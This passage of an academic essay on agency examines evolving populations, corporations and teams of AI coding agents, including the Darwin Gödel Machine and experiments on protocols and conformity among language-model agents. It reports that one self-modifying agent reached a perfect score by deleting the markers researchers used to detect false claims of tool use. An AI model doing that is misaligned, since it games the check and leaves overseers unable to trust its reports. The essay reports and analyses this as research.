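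Some populations restore a balanced sex ratio. When males are scarce, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents with more sons tend to have more grandchildren, and males become more common again. Arthur uses this standard argument to show that a whole population's sex ratio can be under cumulative selection. But the ratio recovers because of the advantage to individual parents, even if the population would grow faster with more females. López-Díaz and Gershenson would not count the recovery as agency, because on their account a system can return to a stable state without having a norm of its own.

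López-Díaz and Gershenson present their account as a research programme, describe its measures as preliminary, and leave the status of social and multicellular collectives open. Someone who accepts only Floridi and Sanders's criteria does not require closure, so she can call the bacteria with an evolved mutation rate an agent at a level of abstraction that omits their repair genes. She will disagree with López-Díaz and Gershenson about what agency requires, not about the bacteria.

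### A genetic algorithm

Engineers have long used selection inside computers to search for good designs. In a genetic algorithm, each member of the population is a candidate solution written as a string of symbols. For example, the problem might be to choose which parcels to load into a van that can carry 10 kg. The four parcels weigh 5, 4, 3 and 2 kg and are worth £10, £7, £5 and £4. The string 1010 means the van takes only the first and third parcels. A string's score is the value of its load, or zero if the load is too heavy.

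| String | Weight | Score | Chance of selection as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 8 kg | 15 | 43% |
| 0101 | 6 kg | 11 | 31% |
| 0011 | 5 kg | 9 | 26% |
| 1101 | 11 kg | 0 | 0% |

The program picks parents at random, with chances proportional to their scores. If it picks 1010 and 0011, cuts each in the middle and swaps the ends, it gets 1011 and 0010. The first fills the van exactly and is the best possible load, worth £19. The program also flips an occasional digit at random, its version of mutation, then scores the new strings and repeats. One could check every possible load of four parcels by hand, but with 100 parcels there are about 10<sup>30</sup> loads.

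As with the plants, each string's share of the population changes while the rules for choosing, cutting and flipping stay the same. If the van's limit fell to 8 kg, the score of 1011 would drop to zero and the population would shift towards other loads. The population therefore passes the test of whether a system would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. To make one of the rules change as well, a programmer can write the mutation rate into each string, so that the rate evolves along with the load.

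Whether an evolving population of programs is autonomous depends on whether we count the scoring as part of the system. If we do, the system runs for thousands of generations with no input, but it has no surroundings to interact with during the run. If we treat the scoring as external, the population interacts with it but cannot produce another generation until the scores arrive. The same choice arose with MENACE when Michie's computer program played both sides of the game.

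In *Self-Organisation of Evolving Agent Populations in Digital Ecosystems*, Briscoe and De Wilde (2012) had to draw this boundary for a larger system. They proposed a network in which small businesses would request software, and a population of program combinations would evolve to meet each request. A combination's fitness depended on how closely its description matched the request. Successful combinations could move to other businesses' computers, and each successful exchange strengthened the link between the computers involved.

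Those links make the network more adaptable than the van's algorithm, because past exchanges affect where later programs go. Briscoe and De Wilde also call the evolving population self-organising because they consider the selection pressure an internal component of it. This is hard to accept when the pressure comes from customers. Briscoe and De Wilde themselves write that without users' requests nothing would drive the system's self-organisation. The claim is more plausible for the network together with its users, but then the requests are no longer external stimuli.

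### Programs that rewrite themselves

In an ordinary genetic algorithm, the members do not control how their offspring differ from them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed this limit in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which describes a population of coding agents that modify their own code. Each agent consists of a language model with fixed weights and an evolving program that gives the model tools and instructions.

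1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and those that have had few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of how it did on a set of programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

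After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for producing several solutions and choosing among them. Performance improved less when the original agent made all the modifications, and when the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

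The comparison with the unchanging modifier matters most for adaptability. In the full system, the agents that score well also write the next agents, so how variation arises changes during the search. The same instruction to improve can lead to a different kind of edit later in the run because a different agent carries it out, whereas in a genetic algorithm the same string produces the same range of offspring in the hundredth generation as in the first. The weaker result with the unchanging modifier suggests that changing the modifier makes a difference.

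The archive also provides something like delayed gratification. Because weaker agents can stay in the archive and have offspring, the line of descent leading to the best agent could include agents that did worse than their parents. But Watson requires a system to acquire this ability through experience, and here the researchers supplied it. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive.

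Once started, the whole system runs for many rounds without a prompt, responds to test results, and uses them to change how it produces new agents. It therefore has a good claim to meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria at a level of abstraction that includes tests, scores and edits, if we count its work on the test problems as acting on an environment. Each coding agent may also meet them, as a single tool-using agent does. The archive's turnover is unusual because the system adds new agents without removing old ones, and it could return to an early agent after dozens of rounds and start again from there.

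### Who sets the measure of success

Zhang and colleagues chose the programming tasks, just as somebody chose the value of each parcel. The system can still be autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, since a clockwork toy moves by itself even though someone else decided where it should go. But because other people chose the tasks, the system has no standard of its own. The same was true of the robot that learned to avoid walls, whose programmers chose its score.

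A system can nevertheless score well on a measure without serving the measure's purpose. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce cases in which an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One resulting agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. Selection favoured whatever raised the score, even when the score no longer measured what the researchers wanted, so this result is not a sign that the system had replaced their goal with its own.

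A population might have its own standard if nobody set a score. The biologist Thomas Ray tried something close to this around 1990 with a simulation called Tierra. He began with a program of 80 instructions that copied itself in a computer's memory, and let copying errors introduce variation. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the older ones, to make room. Parasites of 45 instructions evolved, although Ray had not designed the system to produce them or scored programs for being short. They were too short to copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying instructions.

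Removing the score takes away one outside standard without giving the population a standard of its own. Nobody set a score for the cooperators and free riders either, and selection led that population towards extinction. If its standard had been to keep itself going, it would have been failing in every generation in which free riders spread, but nothing in it would have detected the failure or acted to correct it. A Tierra parasite could be said to do badly when it found no neighbour to copy it. The Tierra population as a whole would have done badly only if the memory had emptied, and the programs did nothing to prevent that except copy themselves.

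## The corporation, whose staff and owners change

Unlike the programs in Tierra, people who work for a company can notice that the whole company is failing and try to save it. A company can also replace its members more thoroughly than a harvester ant colony can, because it has no queen whose death would end it.

The Hudson's Bay Company lasted 355 years. In 1670 Charles II of England granted it a charter and a monopoly on trade around Hudson Bay, in what is now Canada. Each year the shareholders elected a governor, a deputy governor and a committee of seven, and the company could make its own by-laws. When the first governor, Prince Rupert, died in 1682, the Duke of York succeeded him. In 1863 a finance house bought the company and sold shares to the public, so most of the owners changed at once. The company gave up its territory in 1870 and moved from London to Canada in 1970. By then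 Canadians knew it mainly for its department stores, the last of which closed in June 2025.

### How a company outlasts its people

A company can survive its officers because its rules give powers to offices rather than to named people. The Duke of York had the governor's powers as soon as he took office, although his predecessor, Rupert, was dead and could not transfer them.

Records preserve knowledge in a similar way. The company's traders kept daily journals at their posts and sent them to London, so committee members who had never seen the bay could read about events there long after the writers had died. Unwritten procedures can also survive through training or recruitment, as an orchestra's habits can.

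The company's journals are now in a public archive in Winnipeg, where historians read them but nobody uses them to guide trade. The rules in a company's records guide it only while some people treat them as binding. Alan could work MENACE's boxes without knowing what they were for, but a company's staff usually have to interpret its rules, and they can refuse to follow them.

The company's aims changed more than its offices did. It dealt in furs, then also in land, and later in clothes and furniture. It kept the general aim of trading at a profit, and officers who held their posts under existing rules made each change of business.

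### Beliefs and desires without a brain

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) is the best-known defence of the view that companies, courts and states can be agents in their own right. List (2021) restates their three conditions for agency in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and the capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. In a company, the accounts and sales reports that managers rely on could be representational states, and the approved budget a motivational state.

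List and Pettit's simplest agent is a robot that sets fallen objects upright. As Pettit describes it, the robot has to detect that a bottle is lying on its side, then adjust to the bottle's size, shape and distance before lifting it. The robot can meet all three of List and Pettit's conditions without changing its rules, so it does not necessarily count as an agent under Floridi and Sanders's account.

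The two accounts also differ in the other direction, as a river shows. It responds to rain and carries soil away, its bends shift sideways between storms, and a flood can cut a new channel, so that the same rainfall later follows a different course. At a level that records only the rainfall and the river's course, the river arguably meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria, although nobody needs to credit it with beliefs or desires.

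A company can satisfy both accounts. It buys and sells, so it is interactive. If its staff are inside the boundary, it can change without an outside stimulus, as when its directors adopt a new plan on their own initiative. It adapts if it loses money on unpaid bills, then lowers its credit limit and refuses a customer it would have accepted a year earlier.

List argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it literally has that property. Economists and political scientists, he argues, cannot make sense of what some organisations do without treating them as agents. The theory of the firm applies a model of rational choice to companies, and studies of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List does not extend this argument to pedestrians who happen to be on the same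 street, or to workers on strike, because we can fully explain what happens in those cases by the individuals and what they do together.

Whether it is indispensable to treat a company as one agent depends on what we want to explain. Treating it that way helps an economist work out how a rise in the price of steel will affect car production. An economist who wants to know why managers approve takeovers that lose money may need to look at the managers' own pay and ambitions, which a description of the company as one agent leaves out. List's argument therefore supports the company's agency at the level of abstraction that suits the first question, but allows another level at which only the managers appear.

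### Three directors vote on a shop

Suppose a company has three directors and a rule that it opens a new shop if and only if the town has enough customers (*p*) and the company can afford the rent (*q*). Each director's opinions are consistent.

| Director | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Greta | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

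If the board adopts the majority's view on each question, it accepts that there are enough customers and that the rent is affordable, but denies that both are true. The board's views are then inconsistent, even though each member's views are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The directors can avoid the contradiction by voting only on *p* and *q* and drawing the conclusion from the results. The company then opens the shop, although two of the three directors think it should not. If they instead vote only on the conclusion, the company does not open the shop and has no agreed view on whether the problem was customers or rent.

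Under the first procedure, the directors' opinions about the conclusion do not determine the company's decision. Suppose Omar changes his mind on both points, so that he now doubts the customers but not the rent. He still rejects the conclusion, as Greta does, and Ruth still accepts it, so the votes on "*p* and *q*" are the same as before. But *p* now loses by two votes to one, and the company reverses its decision to open the shop.

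A third requirement widens the gap. Suppose *r* is "the company can find staff", and each director rejects a different one of the three requirements. Each requirement then passes by two votes to one, so the company opens a shop that all three directors think is a mistake. List reports formal results that extend this beyond simple majorities. If a group is to be rational across connected questions, its members' views on a question will not in general determine the group's view on that question.

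The directors' opinions on all the questions, together with the procedure, still completely determine the result. List accepts this, and in his summary of the book, *Group agency and social ontology*, he describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations. The dilemma is not evidence of a group mind that adds opinions of its own.

The dilemma does not prove that the board is an agent either. Three strangers asked the same questions by a pollster could give the same answers as the board's members, yet they would have no plans and do nothing together. A group can also be an agent without facing the dilemma. In a company whose founder decides everything, the company's judgement is hers, but the company might still meet all of List and Pettit's conditions.

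Andric (2014), in *Can groups be autonomous rational agents*, argues that List and Pettit's theory counts too many things as agents. Andric claims it implies that a car and its driver together are a rational agent over and above the driver, which is absurd. A defender could answer that the driver's own beliefs and desires already explain where the car goes, so we don't need a second agent to explain it. It is harder to say this about the shop that all three directors opposed, because we have to mention the voting procedure to explain why it opened.

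### Whether only individuals act

Peter French had earlier located a company's agency in what he called its internal decision structure. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises this as an organisational chart and rules for making corporate decisions. The structure combines what various people intend and do into a decision of the company, and it lets us describe one event in two ways. For example, when a buyer signs an order for timber, we can say that she moves a pen or that the company buys timber. The second description would be false if she signed an identical form the day after leaving her job.

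H. D. Lewis had taken the opposite view in 1948, during the debate over whether the Germans as a whole were guilty of the atrocities of the Second World War. He held that respecting the dignity of individuals means accepting that only they act and are responsible for what they do. He thought talk of what a group does is at most shorthand for many individual acts.

Lewis was right to resist guilt by membership, but French's view does not imply it. List insists that we must not treat a group agent's actions as the actions of its members. A clerk in the timber company's payroll office did not buy the timber, and if the purchase was illegal, calling it the company's act gives nobody a reason to blame her.

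In Fourie's judgement, Manuel Velasquez developed the strongest sustained objection to French. Velasquez argues that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that the company carries out and shapes their intentions without having any itself. He holds that only conscious beings literally have intentions, so a company has them only in an "as-if" sense. The part of his argument that depends on consciousness does not count against Floridi and Sanders, whose criteria for agency deliberately leave out mental states.

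Velasquez's claim about origins is harder to dismiss. A critic could cite the shop that nobody wanted as a decision that came from no member's intention. Velasquez could reply that each director intended to vote honestly and abide by the result, and that those intentions, combined through the procedure, led the company to open the shop. That is a fair account of how it happened, but the procedure may have come from directors who died decades ago, and under a different one the same votes would have kept the shop closed. Anyone predicting what the company will do next needs to know the procedure as well as the people.

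In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account of how individuals align their intentions. That account draws on Michael Tomasello's research into the evolution of morality.

### What makes a company one thing

List and Pettit require a group agent to survive changes in its membership, and hold that we can identify it over time by how its beliefs and desires evolve. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, agrees about membership but objects that we cannot trace how something evolves until we know what it is. He starts with the three conditions of *Defining Agency* and focuses on the first, that an agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings.

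Lewis-Martin's test requires a group to have operational closure, like that of a living cell, and precariousness, meaning that its processes would run down without one another. In a university, lecturers need students to teach and administrators to enrol those students and run the payroll, and the administrators would soon have no work if teaching stopped. The group needs people but does not depend on any particular ones. Lewis-Martin gives the example of Apple, which he thinks did not change fundamentally when Steve Jobs died, because Jobs had filled a role that somebody else could take over.

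Under this test, John and Jane are not a group agent if they merely agree to paint their house together, because Jane can carry on when John hurts his back. If they run a business in which John finds the customers and Jane paints, each job depends on the other, and they may be one. If John then leaves and Jane does both jobs, the group agent disappears, even if the business continues under the same name. Lewis-Martin thinks legal status makes no difference, since a drug cartel can be a group agent without legal standing.

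Lewis-Martin also disagrees with List and Pettit about whether a line of bathers who link up to get a lifebelt to a struggling swimmer is an agent. List and Pettit say it is not, because it has no single system of belief and desire. Lewis-Martin counts it as one for as long as the rescue lasts, because each person's place in the line depends on the others. He sees no reason why an agent must last for any particular length of time or have beliefs.

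The closure test is less clear about who belongs to a business. Lewis-Martin says that customers are part of a company's environment, as food is for an animal. But a shop's customers keep it open, and their purchases there would stop if it closed, so they seem to belong to the same circle of mutual support as its staff. He also counts students as part of a university, though they too pay for a service. To exclude customers, he would need a further condition, perhaps that members act under the organisation's rules, which would still include many students but leave out most shoppers.

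His account has an advantage as companies automate their work. A process belongs to the system because of what it sustains, regardless of who or what performs it, so stock-ordering software can be as much a part of a shop as a cashier. He thinks a group agent could in principle continue without any human members.

Martinelli (2023), in *Toward a general model of agency*, also criticises List and Pettit and proposes a wider definition of agency as "autonomous directedness", where being directed at something does not require a mind or a purpose. He wants the framework to cover plants, institutions, machines and even mobs, and he distinguishes active, reactive and proactive agents, with human beings at the highest level. This definition suits an old company, whose activity may still be directed at something that a founder chose and none of the present staff care about. It is harder to say when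 directedness is *autonomous*. A mob and a board of directors can both produce a result that no individual planned, but only the board has a procedure for changing course.

### Who changes the rules

If the board of the shop company stops voting on *p* and *q* separately and votes only on the conclusion, the company will reject a shop that it would have opened before, even if Ruth, Omar and Greta still hold the opinions in the table. The company's transition rule has changed, because the same state and input now lead to a different result, although no director has changed their mind.

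If Greta retires and somebody more optimistic replaces her, the company may also decide differently, but its procedure is the same. An observer who records only proposals and decisions will see a change of rule in this case too, unless they also record the directors' opinions and so see the old rule applied to new opinions. A company's rules can also drift without any vote. Over the years, staff may stop filling in a safety form, until new employees learn the job without ever seeing one. The rule the company follows has then changed, even though the written procedure is the same.

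The people inside a company cannot always amend its charter alone. The Hudson's Bay Company could change its own by-laws, but the Crown had granted its charter and had to approve any changes to it. Members could ask for a change to the charter, which the Crown then made from outside, somewhat as Michie could have changed the number of beads that MENACE received for a win.

If the rule book counts as part of the company's state, as the beads did for MENACE, the company follows one fixed rule, which is to obey the current rules and change them only by the agreed majority. This also holds for organisations that can amend the clause governing amendments, if the description includes that clause.

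Members make these changes by writing proposals and casting votes, but the votes change the company's rule only because an existing procedure gives them that effect. The new rule also binds people who did not vote for it, including employees who join twenty years later. When the directors lower the credit limit after a run of unpaid bills, both they and the company learn something. The company retains that lesson even if all the directors leave the next day, as long as the limit stays in force.

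### A company as an AI system made of people

List suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence in which the "hardware" is social, not electronic. He borrows Rohit Parikh's term "social software" for procedures, such as voting systems, that work like computations carried out by people. On a functional account, then, brains, computers and institutions are three ways of producing agency. Both companies and AI systems have to combine information from many sources, use it to update their representations of the world, and stay reasonably consistent.

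List acknowledges that the comparison has limits. People are parts of a company, and what the company believes and does depends on what they believe and do. Engineers usually only *cause* an AI system to be as it is, and the system may need little from anyone once it is running. The discursive dilemma shows that a group's attitudes can depend on its members' attitudes without matching them question by question. It has no exact counterpart in AI, because an AI system's attitudes need not depend on its engineers' attitudes in this way.

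List uses the parallel mainly to discuss responsibility, which requires more than agency. He sets three conditions for it. The agent must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them, have the information it needs or reasonable access to it, and control what it does. Companies can meet the first condition through ethics committees and compliance departments, which let outsiders challenge a decision with reasons and get reasons back. List proposes that regulators permit powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if those organisations are fit to be held responsible. For autonomous AI systems, he would accept a full transfer of responsibility to legal representatives as an alternative.

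*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, challenges both options for AI. It argues that requiring a moral AI system is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to a group fills a gap in responsibility only if we already have independent grounds for holding that group responsible. The second point applies with some force to companies, since a contract can settle who pays without showing that the company that signed it deserves blame.

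### When those who acted have left

List takes from Pettit the case of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company careless at every level, but the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this a responsibility gap, and argues that holding the company itself responsible could have closed it. He adds that a gap is not enough to show that something is responsible, since a hurricane is not guilty of the damage it does, even when no human is to blame.

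Turnover can also create a gap in responsibility. Suppose a chemical company buried waste in a field in 1985, and a nearby well is now poisoned. The manager who gave the order has retired, the directors are dead, and the shares have been sold many times.

The manager's retirement does not end his responsibility. List distinguishes people who carry out a group's action, people who authorise it, and people who design the organisation that made it possible. Retiring does not change whether the manager held one of these roles in 1985. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, also defends civil and even criminal liability for companies, arguing that a group's responsibility does not reduce to that of individuals. On this view, an investigator can pursue the manager and the company for different things.

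The company can still do much of what we ask of someone who answers for a wrong. It can clean up the field, pay the people who drank the water, and change its procedures. If the disposal records survive, its present staff can find out what happened and explain it, though none of them was there. The records also bear on List's knowledge condition, since a company with a map of the waste in its files has reasonable access to the information even if no employee has read it.

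The company can owe compensation for the waste it buried in 1985 even though its shareholders have changed, because its rights and obligations continue when people leave. A fifty-year lease does not lapse when the person who signed it retires, and a company does not lose its land when its directors die. If the company still owns the field because it bought it in 1985, it can hardly deny responsibility for what it buried there that year. This may seem unfair to present shareholders, some of whom bought their shares last year at a price that took no account of the waste, while those who profited in 1985 have long since sold. But compensation can rest on the company's continuity without implying that the new shareholders did something wrong.

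Continuity alone is not enough to justify punishment. A fine might deter the company from burying waste again, but only if the rule that led to the burial, or something like it, is still in force. If the company replaced that rule in 1995 and has disposed of its waste safely ever since, a fine would correct little. But if managers have passed on the same unwritten habit of cutting corners to their successors, the company is still doing what it did in 1985, and the change of staff does not excuse it.

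None of this works once a company has closed. Its former employees may be alive and its files intact, but it has no directors to question and perhaps no money. List suggests that organisations in high-stakes settings should hold enough assets or insurance to pay for harm. This would help because the money would be in place before anyone knew who would be left to answer for the harm.

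## Teams of AI agents whose members are replaced

A team of AI agents can have its rules turned into code that rejects any work that breaks them, whoever the members are, whereas a company needs its staff to keep following its rules. Engineers can also replace all the members at once, or run the same team many times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a company. Two experiments in 2026 took advantage of this. In one, programming agents made rules for their own team. In the other, the agents had no rules or memories, but the group kept an opinion after the agents that had pushed the group towards it were gone.

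### What a new member inherits

Suppose one programming agent changes how two parts of a program exchange data, while a second agent keeps writing code for the old arrangement. The program breaks, and the two agree to check with each other next time. If a new agent then replaces the second one, it has no record of the agreement. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to make such agreements belong to the team. In this system, eight agents write software together for 336 scheduled steps. They all use the same language model with fixed weights, and each has a role such as leadership, coding or testing.

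A replaced member loses its private memory, its workspace, its commitments to the others, its record of which messages it has read, and what it has learned from experience. The role and its duties remain, and the shared code and documents can too. The team's rules, which Du and colleagues call protocols, also remain. Each protocol specifies when it applies, which role must act, what evidence the work needs, and what happens if that evidence is missing.

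Members make a protocol in four steps:

1. A member reflects on recent work. If the same avoidable mistake keeps happening, it can ask for a rule to prevent it.
2. The language model drafts a proposal that names the problem, the evidence and the roles responsible. The system checks that members can actually do what the rule demands.
3. The proposal goes to a vote. It needs at least two supporters, two approvers, a high enough score from a separate evaluation, and three steps for review.
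4. The system converts the adopted rule into code, which can give some actions priority over others and can reject a change that lacks the required evidence. Members can later amend or retire the rule.

One of the teams was building a small data-storage program. At step 12, a member proposed a rule for changes to public interfaces, the parts of a program that other parts rely on. Before anyone merged such a change into the shared code, someone had to check it against the written specification and run the relevant tests. The team adopted the rule at step 21 and amended it at steps 33 and 59. By the end, the rule had blocked 12 proposed changes, most of them many times, and 11 were later merged, usually after further work. The finished program passed 28 of 35 tests, while the program from a matched team without protocols passed none.

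That run gives too favourable an impression of protocols. Across six matched pairs of runs on the same task, using two language models, teams with protocols did slightly worse on average than teams without them.

### Teams with and without protocols

Du and colleagues tried four arrangements on each of ten programming tasks. They ran every combination three times with each of three language models, for a total of 360 runs. Their main measure sorts the tests into groups and gives credit for a group only when the finished program passes every test in it.

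| Arrangement | Groups of tests passed in full | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 4.7% to 12.3% |
| Eight agents; the language model chooses each action | 16.0% | 11.0% to 21.6% |
| Eight agents; a fixed formula chooses each action | 14.1% | 9.9% to 21.1% |
| The same, with protocols | 19.8% | 14.2% to 25.9% |

The last two arrangements differ only in the protocols, which added 5.7 percentage points, with an interval from 3.0 to 8.6. The gain was 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 4.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 4.9 with GPT-5.6 Terra, although the interval for Terra, from −1.7 to 11.4, includes zero. Du and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the three runs of each task while keeping the ten tasks the same, so they reflect chance variation between runs but not uncertainty about how the system would do on other tasks.

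Teams with protocols also processed 70% more text. In a further analysis of two of the models, Du and colleagues stopped each team with protocols once it had processed as much text as its counterpart without them. The teams with protocols still led by 7.5 points.

Based on these results, protocols probably help a team do better work. But every team kept its original members to the end, so the results are not evidence that the benefit would last if members were replaced.

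### Eight new members with an old rule book

To test that, Du and colleagues started new teams of eight with GPT-5.6 Terra. The new members did not receive the earlier teams' memories or code. Some teams inherited nothing, others received six rules to read, and the rest received the same rules, identically worded, together with the code that enforced them. Each condition had 30 runs, this time measured by the share of individual tests passed.

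| What the new team inherited | Tests passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.4% | 13.2% to 41.1% |
| Rules as text | 34.6% | 24.1% to 46.4% |
| Rules as text, with code to enforce them | 41.2% | 23.4% to 54.5% |

Teams with enforced rules passed 15.8 points more tests than teams that inherited nothing (interval 9.2 to 31.8). Enforcement by itself added 6.5 points (interval 0.7 to 15.6), so its true gain could be close to zero. Enforcement made little difference to the share of whole test groups that teams passed, which was 32.3% with enforced rules, 31.5% with text alone and 18.6% for teams that inherited nothing.

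In another experiment, by contrast, written rules helped very little. Teams using Claude Opus 4.6 made their own rules as they worked, but the system no longer converted the rules into code. These teams passed 15.0% of the groups in full, compared with 14.0% for teams using the same model with no protocols. Teams whose rules the system did convert passed 22.2%, and the interval for their lead over the teams with only written rules runs from 3.5 to 10.9 points. Perhaps Terra follows written rules more reliably than Opus, or perhaps the six inherited rules were better.

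The second explanation is plausible because Du and colleagues edited what the old teams had left behind to produce the six rules. They chose concerns that had come up repeatedly in different runs, rewrote them, and dropped clauses that the system could not check. One rule forbids members to approve their own changes, and another forbids them to repeat a failed test until either the change or the shared code is different. The researchers did not use the new teams' results to choose the rules.

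The teams in the transfer experiment had entirely new members, and they also could not propose, adopt or revise protocols. In the main experiment, teams changed their rules but kept the same members. Each experiment therefore supports half of the claim that a team keeps adapting as its members are replaced. Du and colleagues leave gradual turnover to future work.

A test of the whole claim could replace one of the team's eight original members every 40 steps, so that none remained by step 320, while the team continued to make rules. The claim would be well supported if a newcomer met a new kind of problem and got the team to amend a rule written by members who had all left.

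By Floridi and Sanders's standard, the teams in the main experiment adapt at a level of abstraction that records requests and their results. A request to merge a change that would have succeeded at step 10 fails at step 30 because of what happened in between. If the list of protocols counts as part of the team's state, however, the team follows one fixed procedure for making and applying rules, as MENACE does when its beads count as part of its state. The new teams in the transfer experiment only store a rule that others learned. Their members still learn individually, but the part of the team that outlasts them has stopped changing.

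### Fifty agents without memories

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep almost no information that would be lost if they were replaced. Their standard population has 50 agents that all run the same language model. Each supports one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". At each step, a program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the opinions the other 49 support, and asks which opinion it supports. The agent does not see its own previous opinion and has no memory of earlier steps. The program also shuffles the list and gives every agent a new random name at each step, so an agent cannot track any other agent over time.

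If *N*<sub>A</sub> agents support opinion A and *N*<sub>B</sub> support B, the balance of opinion in a population of *N* is

*m* = (*N*<sub>A</sub> − *N*<sub>B</sub>) / *N*

It is 1 when everyone supports A, −1 when everyone supports B, and 0 when the population is evenly divided. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at different values of *m*. For nearly all of nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted well:

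*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so *P* rises from 0 to 1. The parameter β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their bias towards A. Physicists use the same formula for a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside magnetic field.

With the invented values β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A about 60% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, the chance falls to about 6%. An evenly divided population will usually drift towards A, because the slight preference creates a majority that attracts more agents. If nearly everyone supports B at the start, the population will tend to stay there, since almost every agent the program asks will follow the majority.

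On average, the population settles where *m* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)). In this example there are two such stable points, one with about 49 agents supporting A and the other with about 48 supporting B. The second exists only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is smaller than

*h*<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is about 0.27 when β is 2. If the agents' bias towards A were 0.3, a population that began with B would drift back to A.

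De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned when it settles on an opinion against its own bias. They use the term whether or not the opinion is wrong, and their pairs of opinions include coffee and tea. With Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60% of the pairs had two stable points. The proportion was about 60% for the Gemini model they tested and 30% for the ChatGPT model.

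### Adding stubborn agents and taking them away

In the next experiments, De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to the list that the 50 regular agents saw, and later removed the stubborn agents. For one pair, "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the regular agents normally settled on the first. Adding 35 stubborn supporters of the second reversed the majority, and the new majority lasted after the stubborn agents were removed. For "renewable energy" and "non-renewable energy", the population went back to renewable energy once the stubborn agents were removed, even when 225 of them had supported non-renewable energy.

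The formula also gives the number of stubborn agents needed to tip a population. If there are *z* stubborn agents for every regular agent, and they all support B, the balance of opinion on the list is (*m* − *z*)/(1 + *z*), and the regular agents respond to that instead of *m*. With the invented values above, and ignoring chance, it would take at least 15 stubborn agents to tip 50 regular agents from A to B. Measured thresholds were close to the predicted ones. De Marzo and colleagues report that, for some pairs, fewer than 10% of agents needed to be stubborn to tip a population of 50 or more.

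They also varied the number of stubborn agents gradually, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. With the same number of stubborn agents, the regular agents' opinion depended on which side had been stronger before. Part of this difference may only be delay, because the program ran for 50 steps at each new setting before measuring. If each step updates one agent, about a third of the agents would not have been updated in that time. Better evidence for a lasting effect comes from the removal of the 35 stubborn agents, and from runs that began with 95% of the agents on the side their bias opposed. In those runs, the population generally kept its opinion when the theory predicted two stable points, and otherwise returned to the opinion it was biased towards.

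Larger groups may get stuck more easily. De Marzo and colleagues tested three of the models in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, agents followed the majority at least as strongly as in smaller ones, and their own bias tended to be weaker. The wording of the question mattered less. Five versions all produced the same kind of curve, although for some pairs the wording could determine whether there were two stable points. It is less certain that agents would behave like this outside such a simple set-up. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent assessments that found language-model agents inconsistent and biased in social simulations.

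### A memory that no member has

De Marzo and colleagues describe the lasting majority as a collective memory, because no agent remembers anything and no weights change. However, the program keeps a record of the current opinions outside the agents, and every agent reads nearly all of it before answering.

The population stores a state but does not adapt, at least at a level that includes this list. Its rule, the formula with its particular β and *h*, is the same before the stubborn agents arrive and after they leave, and only *m* differs. An observer who records the question and the majority's answer, but not the list, will see the answer to the same question change and may call that a change of rule.

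Even for that observer, the population retains much less than a Relic team does. It keeps one answer to one question, whereas the team's rule about public interfaces applied to changes written after the team adopted it. The study gives no evidence that tipping a population on one pair of opinions would change how it responds to another pair, or make it better at resisting the next group of stubborn agents.

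Removing the stubborn agents left in place the 50 regular agents whose opinion lasted. A full test of turnover would replace all 50 of them as well. Yet replacing one may make no difference, because the agents have no memory and do not see their previous answers. A new agent with the same model would read the list and choose an opinion, just as an old agent does whenever the program asks it. Replacing the agents one at a time should therefore leave the majority as it was.

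The result could be different if many newcomers arrived together and chose their opinions before seeing the list. In the invented population, about 48 of the 50 agents support B. If each newcomer chose as an agent does in an evenly divided group, replacing about 33 agents at once would be enough to send the population back towards A, but replacing 20 would not. De Marzo and colleagues did not try replacing agents this way, but their formula makes the prediction easy to test.

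### Weights, files or interaction

A team's behaviour could last after its members are replaced because all its members run on the same model, because the team keeps files that new members read or that the system enforces, or because members influence one another. To find out which, researchers have to change one of these while keeping the others fixed.

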